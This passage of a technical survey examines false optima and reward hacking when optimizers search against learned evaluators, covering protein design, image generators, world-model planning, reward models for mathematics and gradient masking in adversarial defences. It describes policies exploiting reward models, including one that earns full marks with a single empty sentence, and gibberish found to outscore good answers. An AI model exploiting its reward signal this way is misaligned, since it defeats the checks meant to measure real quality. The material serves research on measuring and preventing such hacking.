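Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, dealt with false optima by looking for them during the evaluator's training. Their method, COMs, takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator $r$. If $\mu$ is the resulting set of designs and $\mathcal D$ the dataset, the evaluator then minimizes

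$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(r(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[r(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[r(x)]\Big).$$

The first term of the loss fits the model to the measurements. The second lowers the scores of designs found by gradient ascent and raises those of real designs, much as conservative Q-learning does for a critic. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the scores.

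The true value of a new design found by gradient ascent is unknown, whereas a slightly altered picture of a dog can still be labeled a dog. COMs therefore lowers the design's score whether or not the design is good.

The table gives the *Design-Bench* results for five tasks. A value of 1 usually equals the best value in a larger dataset that the methods can't see.

| Task | Size of a design | Best training design | Plain ascent | COMs |
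|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Superconductor composition | 86 numbers | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Shape of the Ant robot | 60 numbers | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 56 numbers | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Weights of a Hopper controller | 5,126 numbers | 1.0 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Ant is the clearest case of false optima. Plain ascent started from the 128 best designs in the dataset, and after 200 steps the best resulting design performed about half as well as the best starting design. REINFORCE, which used only an evaluator's scores, did no better, at 0.266, so this failure doesn't require the evaluator's gradient.

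Plain ascent matched COMs on the DNA task, perhaps because the dataset already covered about half of all possible sequences. It beat COMs on superconductors, where COMs may have lowered the scores of good designs along with bad ones. The superconductor result is weaker evidence than the others because the "true" values come from another learned model, a random forest. Its predictions are averages of measured temperatures, so it can return a plausible temperature even for an impossible material.

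The number of dimensions doesn't explain which tasks went wrong, since a superconductor design has more dimensions than an Ant design. But the robot tasks are unusually sensitive to small design changes. In D'Kitty, turning one front leg slightly can ruin an otherwise good robot, and an evaluator trained on scattered examples can easily miss such a sudden drop in performance.

The 2021 paper also reports the median score of the 128 designs, and both methods look worse by that measure. On Hopper, the median was 0.092 for plain ascent and 0.375 for COMs, while the best training design scored 1.0. On Ant, COMs prevented most of the damage, but its median design scored 0.519, slightly below the best training design.

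COMs averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks in that paper, and plain ascent averaged 0.750. Ant and Hopper account for the whole gap, since the differences on the other five tasks roughly cancel out. Plain ascent could also reach good designs if someone stopped it at the right step, but its designs soon got worse after that. COMs was much less sensitive to the number of steps.

### Smoothing the evaluator

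Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, blamed the false optima on the jaggedness of neural networks. They first train the evaluator to stay accurate when random noise disturbs its inputs and the worst small change disturbs its weights. Before each step of ascent they then adjust the weights $\theta$ again, within a small range, to minimize

$$\big\lVert\nabla_x r(x_t;\theta)\big\rVert+\alpha\big(r(x_t;\theta)-r(x_t;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2.$$

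This makes the score less steep at the current design $x_t$ while keeping the score itself about the same.

On six tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, RoMA averaged 1.705, COMs 1.589 and plain gradient ascent 1.237, where 1 is the score of the best design in the training data. We would expect this improvement if jagged slopes were the main source of falsely high scores.

Plain ascent did surprisingly well on the robots in that version. It scored 399.9 on Ant, compared with 378.8 for COMs and 108.5 for the best training design, and it also beat COMs on D'Kitty. In the later version, it made Ant designs worse than its starting designs. *Design-Bench* attributes such differences from earlier papers to how it standardized the datasets. Even when the task is nominally the same, whether ascent finds real improvements can apparently depend on which designs the evaluator was trained on.

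RoMA has not done well in later comparisons. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 25 methods on five tasks, taking most of the older methods' results from a previous paper.

| Method | Average rank out of 25 | Ant | DNA, 8 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues' own method | 3.1 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| Evaluator trained to rank designs | 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.977 |
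| COMs | 10.3 | 0.916 | 0.953 |
| Plain ascent | 12.0 | 0.273 | 0.969 |
| RoMA | 20.1 | 0.430 | 0.665 |

Smoothing helped on Ant but hurt results on the DNA task. Its penalty applies to the whole gradient, including the part that points towards better designs. The COMs paper had warned that smoothing might not work when the true objective is jagged. COMs' small lead over plain ascent in average rank is also misleading, because ranks don't show the size of the failure on Ant.

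Qian and colleagues' own method uses the gradient more cautiously. It links designs from the dataset into paths toward better ones, using the gradient only to choose which existing design comes next. A diffusion model then learns from these paths and proposes new designs.

The second-best method trains its evaluator to rank designs instead of predicting their values. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a wider call for this change. Training on rankings is unlikely to prevent reward hacking in image generators, because their reward models already learn from comparisons and are still exploited.

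### An accurate evaluator can still pick bad designs

A good fit to the data doesn't protect against false optima, because a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the one design that a search selects. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that an evaluator can account for almost all the variation in true quality and still give its highest score to the worst design.

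They also calculated how much selection alone inflates scores. If the evaluator's errors average zero and have a typical size $\sigma$, the top-scoring of $N$ candidates is overestimated by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ on average. For a million candidates, this limit is $7.4\sigma$, and independent normal errors can produce an average overestimate of at least $3.0\sigma$.

A better test copies the way the evaluator will be used. Ma and Zhao draw a pool of candidates, use the evaluator to choose one, and measure only that one. Across 432 trained evaluators, a measure based on this procedure had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 with how well searches performed, while the correlation for $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, was as low as 0.33.

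Qian and colleagues asked where an evaluator has to be accurate for ascent to work. They proved a guarantee for objectives with a single smooth hill (concave functions, after reversing the sign of their minimization problem). Let $\zeta$ be the largest error in the evaluator's gradient at any point the search visits, $G$ the steepest true slope, and $R$ the width of the search region. With a suitable step size, the average of the points visited in $T$ steps falls short of the best true value by at most

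$$\frac{(G+\zeta)R}{\sqrt T}+\zeta R.$$

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. Even large errors elsewhere don't matter. This fits the robot critics, whose slopes mattered more than their values, and gives a condition under which ascent should find real optima. The condition is hard to check in advance because the evaluator's errors affect where the search goes.

### Proteins optimized against AlphaFold

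Protein design offers a laboratory test of these ideas. AlphaFold2 is a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and reports a confidence level for the prediction. A designer can use this confidence as a score and search for sequences that AlphaFold2 predicts will fold into a definite shape.

Such sequences often failed when Wicky and colleagues tried to produce them in 2022. They had searched by random mutation, so gradient ascent didn't cause the failures. In the same year, Dauparas and colleagues kept the predicted shapes but used another network, ProteinMPNN, to choose new sequences for them. Many of the redesigned proteins then worked. The shapes were apparently sound, and much of the error lay in the sequences the search had chosen.

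BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, does use the gradient. It designs binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its steps:

1. BindCraft starts from a random sequence. A version of AlphaFold2 for protein complexes predicts how the binder and target fit together, and BindCraft backpropagates from the confidence scores and the contacts between the two proteins to the binder's sequence.
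2. SolubleMPNN, a relative of ProteinMPNN, chooses new amino acids for the parts of the binder that don't touch the target.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 for single proteins predicts the structure again. BindCraft discards designs with low confidence, and those whose predicted position on the target has shifted by 6 ångströms or more.

*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that between 10% and 100% of the tested designs bound, depending on the target. The newsletter Plenty of Room gives an average of 46%. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2 Binders* reports that earlier methods based on physical energy calculations generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets.

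An independent group got more mixed results when it used BindCraft, without tuning, to design peptides, which are much shorter than the proteins BindCraft was built to design. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but none of the peptides for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface showed detectable binding.

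### Why these designs worked

Protein design differs from pixel-level ascent because a protein sequence is discrete. During ascent, BindCraft allows each position to hold a mixture of amino acids, which no real protein can have. The Australian Protein Design Initiative's *BindCraft Background* explains that the search runs in four stages, which gradually narrow each mixture to a single amino acid. This probably removes exploits that depend on impossible mixtures. It also rules out the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, since the smallest change to a finished sequence is a whole amino acid.

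The redesign step replaces much of what ascent produced, as in the 2022 work, but keeps the amino acids ascent chose where the protein touches the target. If ascent on AlphaFold2 found only false optima, these binders should almost never have worked. Their success is the best evidence in the protein case that following the gradient of a learned evaluator can lead to a design that works in the real world. A successful test shows that a protein binds, but not that it is close to the best possible binder.

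The filter makes the success rates harder to interpret, because laboratories test only the designs that pass it. Filtering alone can raise success rates substantially. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, checking designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar network, RoseTTAFold, raised the success rate nearly tenfold. Those designs came from an energy-based method and had not been optimized against either network. BindCraft's filter is less independent because it is closely related to the evaluator used in the search, so it could share some of the same errors.

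*Overconfident*, from the biotechnology company A-Alpha Bio, reports that one score based on structure-prediction confidence reliably filters out many non-binders but is poor at distinguishing strong binders from designs that merely look plausible.

Other recent pipelines also reach high success rates, so BindCraft's results don't show that ascent is the best way to search. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* combines a generative model with a search guided by confidence scores, and the company reports success rates of up to 63.5% in a campaign covering 133 targets. Anthropic had its Claude models run open-source design tools and sent every design they delivered to outside laboratories. Of the 1,320 designs, 27% bound, compared with 49% of those that Claude ranked first for each target. If the first-ranked designs had mostly been exploits, they should have bound less often than the rest.

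Laboratory results can also be wrong. Ma and Zhao describe a materials project in which a neural network screened millions of candidate crystals and researchers reported making dozens of new compounds in an automated laboratory. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds claimed as new were misidentified or already known.

The BindCraft results don't include a test of the designs that the filter rejects. A laboratory could make a random sample of the sequences that scored highly during ascent, without redesigning or filtering them, and count how many bind. A rate close to that of the finished designs would mean that ascent on AlphaFold2 mostly finds real binders, while a much lower rate would mean that many of its high scores are false and that redesign and filtering account for most of BindCraft's success.

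## Does following the gradient cause more hacking than sampling?

An optimizer can exploit an evaluator without using its gradient. The protein designs that fooled AlphaFold2 in 2022 came from random mutation, and REINFORCE spoiled the Ant robots about as badly as gradient ascent did. The gradient could still make hacking worse by leading a policy to flaws that sampling would miss, or it could just lead the policy to the same flaws sooner. For a smooth evaluator, the second is more likely in theory.

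### Two estimates of one gradient

Suppose a policy's output is $x=\mu(\theta)+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. There are two ways to write the derivative of the average score $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,r(x)\right].$$

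The first expression is the pathwise gradient, and the second is the score-function estimator, which REINFORCE uses and which needs only the value of $r$. Both are the derivative of the same number, so they are equal. With enough samples per update, a policy would take the same step either way. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) makes this point about image generators, where the two methods estimate the same gradient over the same noisy denoising chain.

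A KL penalty doesn't change this. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) gives the usual KL-penalized optimum for policy-gradient training too. That optimum depends on the reward, the penalty weight and the starting policy, but not on how the optimizer estimates its gradient.

The estimates do differ in noise. If the evaluator is linear, $r(x)=w^\top x$, every pathwise sample returns exactly $w$. A score-function sample, after subtracting the average score, returns $(w^\top\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$, which averages to $w$ but has total variance $(d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2$. The optimizer needs about $d+1$ samples before the noise is no larger than the signal, which is seven for a robot arm with six torques and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 color picture. Less careful estimates have higher variance, and *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators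 for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) notes that the variance of the simplest one can grow with $d^2$. Processing one sample takes about the same computation with either method, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), so the gradient's advantage is that it needs fewer samples.

In the toy linear evaluator, the share of each gain that is false is also the same for both methods. Any difference in the kind of hacking must come from something these calculations leave out.

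### What can still separate them

Policy noise smooths the evaluator. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $r$, then for small $\sigma$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]\approx r(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H(x).$$

The trace is strongly negative at a narrow peak, so a policy that climbs this average tends to avoid such peaks. *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025) derives the same kind of term for methods that estimate gradients from function values alone. The effect can be large. For a critic error of $0.01\sin(1000a)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 shrinks the maximum slope from 10 to about 0.1, but it leaves the slope of a linear error unchanged.

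The smoothing comes from the noise, though, not the estimator. A pathwise method with the same policy noise follows the gradient of the same smoothed score, although its estimates vary more when the errors are jagged. In the sine example, the error adds a variance of about 50 to each pathwise sample but only about 6 to each score-function sample. In practice, gradient methods can run without the noise that sampling methods need. DRaFT's usual sampler adds none after the initial draw. Clark and colleagues got similar results from a sampler that adds noise at every step, so this difference may not matter much for image generators.

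Truncated backpropagation breaks the equality. Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the weight update from the last denoising step alone and the update from longer stretches of the chain. Beyond 30 steps, the two were nearly at right angles. DRaFT with $K=1$ therefore moves the weights in a different direction from reinforcement learning on the same reward, rather than in the same direction with less noise. It gives no direct credit to the early steps, which set the layout, so truncation might favour changes in texture over changes in content.

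*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) explains that when a reward jumps instead of varying smoothly, the pathwise estimate of the gradient can be biased while the score-function estimate stays correct on average. Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for small JPEG files to their training. File size changes in whole bytes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a pathwise method would learn nothing from it. Reinforcement learning, which relies on sampling, did exploit the reward, and the pictures lost fine detail and moved towards large dark areas of nearly constant colour.

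Text poses a similar difficulty because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a gradient method has to search over mixtures of tokens, as BindCraft does with amino acids. Most of the evidence about hacking in language models therefore comes from methods that use only scores.

Finally, noise in a score-function estimate can itself make the pictures worse. When a reward is computed from a frozen image encoder's output, the input gradient has no component along changes to the picture that, to first order, leave that output the same. A score-function estimate from a finite batch usually has at least a small component along such changes, so the policy can drift in those directions and the pictures can get worse while the score stays level. The policy isn't exploiting a false gradient in the reward, but someone who looked only at the finished pictures might call this reward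 hacking.

### Three yardsticks

Whether one optimizer hacks more than another depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Hacking per query is the amount of hacking after a given number of scored outputs, which matters for how long a developer has to notice the problem. Hacking per unit of KL is the amount at a given distance from the starting policy. Hacking per unit of score is the amount after a given rise in the learned score, which shows how much of that rise reflects real improvement.

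A linear evaluator gives a baseline for comparing the two methods. If the policy's outputs are normally distributed, shifting their average along the gradient until the score rises by $t$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of $t^2/2$ from the original policy. Best-of-N sampling gives a KL of $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. The best of 1,000 samples scores 3.24 standard deviations above average at a KL of 5.91, while the gradient shift reaches the same score at a KL of 5.25.

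| Yardstick | Gradient ascent against best-of-N on a linear evaluator |
|---|---|
| Per query | Gradient ascent is far faster, and its lead grows with the size of the shift |
| Per unit of KL | Nearly equal |
| Per unit of score | Equal |

An experiment that matches gradient ascent and sampling only on the number of queries will almost always find more hacking with gradient ascent. This could be because gradient ascent reaches the same outputs sooner. To show that it leads to worse outputs, an experiment has to compare the two methods at equal score.

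KL is harder to interpret, as the best-known study of overoptimization illustrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning on language models. Neither method uses the reward model's input gradient. A large reward model stood in for true quality, and smaller ones learned from its labels. With $D=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score followed

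$$D\,(\alpha-\beta D)\ \text{ for best-of-N},\qquad D\,(\alpha-\beta\ln D)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were different for each method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

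They warned that KL is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized, since the policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward. Estimator noise would produce this kind of movement. If two sampling methods can follow different curves against KL, then a different curve for a gradient method wouldn't show that the gradient caused the difference.

Later studies have focused more on reward models than on optimizers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Coste and colleagues that overoptimization occurs alongside drift away from the reward model's training data. The paper also tests reward models that grade each step of a written solution, using both a gradient attack and reinforcement learning.

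### Image generators

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, which applies REINFORCE to the denoising steps of a diffusion model. Both maximized the LAION aesthetic score on the 45 animal prompts. DDPO's developers supplied corrected results because a bug had affected the published ones. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, which implies that it needed fewer than 250 images, or about 60 training steps, to reach a similar score.

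A factor of 200 is large but far below the 150,000 from the linear calculation. DDPO's samples are already pictures, and they differ more in style and lighting than in independent pixels. If most of the available aesthetic score lies along those few directions, a sampling method doesn't need to explore the other directions.

Clark and colleagues' result concerns speed, since they don't compare DRaFT's pictures with DDPO's at the same score. *GARDO* treats reward hacking as a problem for both policy-gradient training and reward backpropagation. Its examples of hacking include visual noise, which people might otherwise take as a sign of gradient ascent.

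Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They trained an image generator that uses only five or eight denoising steps (the student) to imitate one that uses many more (the teacher). The student starts with the teacher's weights, and its reward is the similarity between its image and the teacher's, measured either by CLIP alone or by four frozen networks together. They trained some students with the reward gradient and others with PPO, a form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning that limits the size of each update. Both methods used the same reward, starting weights, batch size and number of epochs. The reference measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs, where lower is better.

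| Teacher and reward | Before training | Reward gradient | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model, CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| ImageNet model, four networks | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, four networks | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row. In the ImageNet experiments, the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the learning rates also differed. The Stable Diffusion results are more convincing. With CLIP as the reward, the student trained on the gradient ended up no better than it started.

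Tighkhorshid and colleagues suggest that the gradient follows directions that raise the score without improving the picture, while sampling follows them only on average and with some smoothing. That may be right, but these results can't confirm it. The gradient runs also used a noise-free denoising chain and a truncated backward pass. More importantly, the comparison omits the reward each method reached, so we can't tell whether the gradient runs were hacking, with a higher reward and worse pictures, or had simply trained badly and ended with a lower reward.

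The training length may also have favoured reinforcement learning. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose one length for each teacher by monitoring image quality on held-out inputs, and a length that suits a slow optimizer could train a fast one past its best point.

Reinforcement learning also led to overoptimization. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a Stable Diffusion run from 20 epochs to 50, quality held for a few epochs and then declined. Structured artefacts were visible by epoch 35, after only about 560 scored images (16 per epoch). So a method that never computes the input gradient can also start hacking quickly, at least when it begins close to a good solution and trains few weights. The same rewards stayed useful for longer on the 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures, which Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute to the smaller space the policy has to search. Size therefore seems to affect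 how soon sampling leads to hacking, too.

### Planning with a world model

Two studies of planning appear to contradict each other. Both use world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The planner is given a picture of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. It can follow the world model's gradient with respect to the actions, or use the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them.

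Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the difference between the true and predicted distance to the goal:

$$\Delta=L_{\text{simulator}}-L_{\text{model}}.$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the plan is worse than the model predicts. On PointMaze, a navigation task, gradient planning steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the true one, so the gap grew. The cross-entropy method reduced both and left almost no gap. When the planners could replan along the way, the gradient planner solved 68% of the mazes and the cross-entropy method solved 92%.

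Agrawal and colleagues considered two causes. The gradient might lead to states the model has never seen, or the model's input gradients might be too irregular to follow. They tested the first by running the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and training the model on the results. This raised success to 88% but didn't shrink the gap. They tested the second with adversarial training on slightly altered states and actions, which smoothed the predicted distance as a function of the actions. The gap shrank and success rose to 98%, higher than with the cross-entropy method. On this task, irregular gradients probably did more harm than missing data, as the adversarial-example account predicts.

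Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method can also end in adversarial plans. On Wall, a task that requires getting through a door between two rooms, the method's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, even as the predicted distance kept improving. In seven of their 13 combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

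The two studies agree where they overlap, on one of the other six combinations. On PointMaze with DINO-WM, the world model that Agrawal and colleagues used, the cross-entropy method solved 50 problems and its final plan failed on none of them. Agrawal and colleagues measured their gap on a task where this planner happens to be safe, so its robustness there is only weak evidence about sampling in general.

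Replanning also hides the problem, because a planner that can correct itself often recovers from a bad plan. With replanning, the cross-entropy method solved 82% of Agrawal and colleagues' Wall problems. Tian and colleagues got 88% with replanning, under a standard protocol that stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to get worse.

The flaw on Wall was a broad error rather than a jagged slope. In the training data, the recorded positions moved only half as far per action as the agent in the pictures did. The model learned this mistake and underestimated the effect of each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, the share of solved problems that the final plan no longer solved fell from 52% to 5%. Smoothing doesn't remove a broad error like this, so a sampling method can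 find it easily. Irregular slopes like those on PointMaze seem to be a bigger problem for gradient planners. Two tasks are weak evidence for this division, but the smoothing argument predicts it.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much true cost changes per unit of predicted cost, which is rarely reported. After 10 rounds of search on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so the planner was by then selecting mostly on the model's errors. This share would stay constant in the toy linear evaluator, but here it fell even though the search used no gradient.

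The bad plans were hard to recognize. Tian and colleagues tried several novelty scores, which measure how unusual a predicted outcome looks compared with the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failing plans from successful ones, these scores reached at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on a cube-moving task. The planner had optimized the predicted outcome to look like the goal, so it looked realistic whether or not the plan worked. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on the cube task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a way the model predicted wrongly.

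Which inputs the gradient is taken with respect to may matter more than whether a planner uses one. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that adjusts both the actions and the predicted scenes along a route. A tiny change to a scene could make the model predict that the goal was one step away from almost anywhere, much like an adversarial change to a photograph. The gradients with respect to actions behaved much better. Psenka and colleagues therefore blocked the gradient through the scenes but not through the actions, and their planner outperformed the cross-entropy method on long tasks. This fits the argument that small errors add up, because a scene has far more dimensions than an action.

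Sampling can work poorly when there are many dimensions to search. When Agrawal and colleagues planned human body movements with 48 numbers per action, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient planning on the longest sequences, even without adversarial training. A search that is too weak to find an evaluator's flaws may also miss good plans.

### Text and reward models

Tiwari and colleagues used both kinds of optimizer to test the same step-grading reward models on mathematics problems. The gradient attack added up to 100 tokens to solutions that contained mistakes. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write whole solutions that scored well.

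| Reward model | Gradient attack | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | Score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 | Score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | Score fell from 0.66 to 0.44 | Score reached 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Both methods fooled the Skywork model, but only reinforcement learning fooled the Qwen model, and it did so within 100 steps. The policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error for the reward model to penalize.

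The gradient attack could not have found this answer, because the Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the attack could add text to a flawed solution but not remove the flaw. The comparison therefore shows that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train on, but not that reinforcement learning is the stronger optimizer.

Reinforcement learning raised scores from the Skywork model partly by exploiting style. The trained policy's solutions scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy's. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Better mathematics can't explain most of the rest, because accuracy stayed so low.

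Sampling can even find inputs that resemble classic adversarial examples. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that leading reward models rate highly, using only their scores. The search produced obvious gibberish that nearly always scored above good answers written by GPT-5. Random strings of tokens scored very low, so the gibberish didn't score highly just because it was unfamiliar. It had to be found by searching, like the inputs used to attack image classifiers.

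### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give both methods the same frozen evaluator, starting policy, trainable weights and policy noise. Either the gradient runs would backpropagate through the whole chain, or the reinforcement-learning runs would credit only the last few steps that the gradient runs use. Each method would have its own tuned learning rate, since a rate that suits a noisy gradient estimate may be wrong for a precise one. The experimenters would save checkpoints throughout training and have people judge them, then plot true quality against the learned score, KL and the number of queries.

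If following the gradient only raises the score faster than reinforcement learning does, the two methods' curves of quality against score should coincide. If it leads to worse flaws, its curve should fall below the other before the score gets very high. Two further runs would help explain any difference. If estimator noise was the cause, reinforcement learning with much larger batches should behave more like the gradient method. If smoothing was the cause, a gradient method with more policy noise should behave more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

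Tighkhorshid and colleagues' experiment has much of this design, including the shared reward and starting weights, and sampling did better in it. It lacks the comparison at equal score, the matched noise and the human judges. Tian and colleagues measured how much of the predicted gain was real, but only for planners that sample. Repeating that measurement with a gradient planner on Wall would take little work, because the world model and the simulator are already available.

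## Can a reward model look safe only because its gradient is uninformative?

Tiwari and colleagues' gradient attack could only add text to a flawed solution, so it failed on a reward model that reinforcement learning fooled. A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient doesn't help find high-scoring bad outputs, even though they exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and researchers who build defences for image classifiers have mistaken it for robustness many times.

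### Masking in classifiers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a classifier without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but a small change to an image can still flip the label.

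They got around such defences by training a second network, the substitute, to imitate the original network's answers. They then used the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples and tried them on the original. In one test, the original was a digit classifier trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method. The sizes in the table are the largest change per pixel.

| Size in training | Size in attack | Success using the classifier's own gradient | Success using the substitute's gradient |
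|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

An attack that uses a classifier's own gradient should find its flaws more reliably than one that doesn't. After training with small input changes, the first attack did much worse than the second, so part of the classifier's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. After training with larger changes, both attacks almost always failed at a perturbation size of 0.3, which looks like real robustness.

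Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They described three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its input.
- **Stochastic gradients** change randomly each time the network runs.
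- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or become enormous on their way back through a very long computation.

One of the seven defences turned each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The defence had made the network easier to fool, apparently because the network had trained against a weak attack.

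Such failures continued. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a re-evaluation of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, all of which failed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that have failed. The most recent large re-evaluation covers language models. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences in 2025 and reported success rates above 90%. Masking doesn't explain all of these failures, since some developers had only tested their defences against weak attacks.

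### Saturation, rounding and randomness in a reward model

Each type has a counterpart in reward models, although most evidence comes from classifiers. Masking would also hide the useful part of the gradient, so training a generator on a masked reward model should produce little improvement as well as little reward hacking.

Saturated scores are the simplest case. Suppose a reward model computes an internal score $u(x)$ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, $r=\sigma(u)$. Its input gradient is then

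$$\nabla_x r=r(1-r)\,\nabla_x u.$$

At $u=-10$ the factor $r(1-r)$ is about 0.000045, which alone does little harm because common optimizers rescale small gradients. But at $u=-20$ the factor is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which one common 16-bit number format rounds to zero. The generator then gets no gradient, even if a modest change to the picture would raise $u$ to 10. Maximizing $u$ instead of $r$ solves the problem, and both rank all pictures in the same order.

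*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradient masking in a classifier for paper ballots. Attacks that could change every pixel by any amount should have reduced its accuracy to zero, but one attack left it at 16%. The attacks' loss function caused this, so the masking came from the attack as much as from the network.

Rounding has a similar effect. If a reward model first rounds a picture's brightness to whole levels or compresses the picture as a JPEG, its score changes in jumps and the derivative between jumps is zero. Reinforcement learning can still exploit such a score, as it did with Tighkhorshid and colleagues' reward for small files.

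Athalye and colleagues run the rounding step as usual but ignore it when computing derivatives, as if it had left the picture unchanged. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression with differentiable operations for their own compression rewards. Ignoring a step works only if it leaves the picture almost unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this method works well against filters and JPEG compression but much less well against defences that clean images with a diffusion model, because these alter even normal images considerably.

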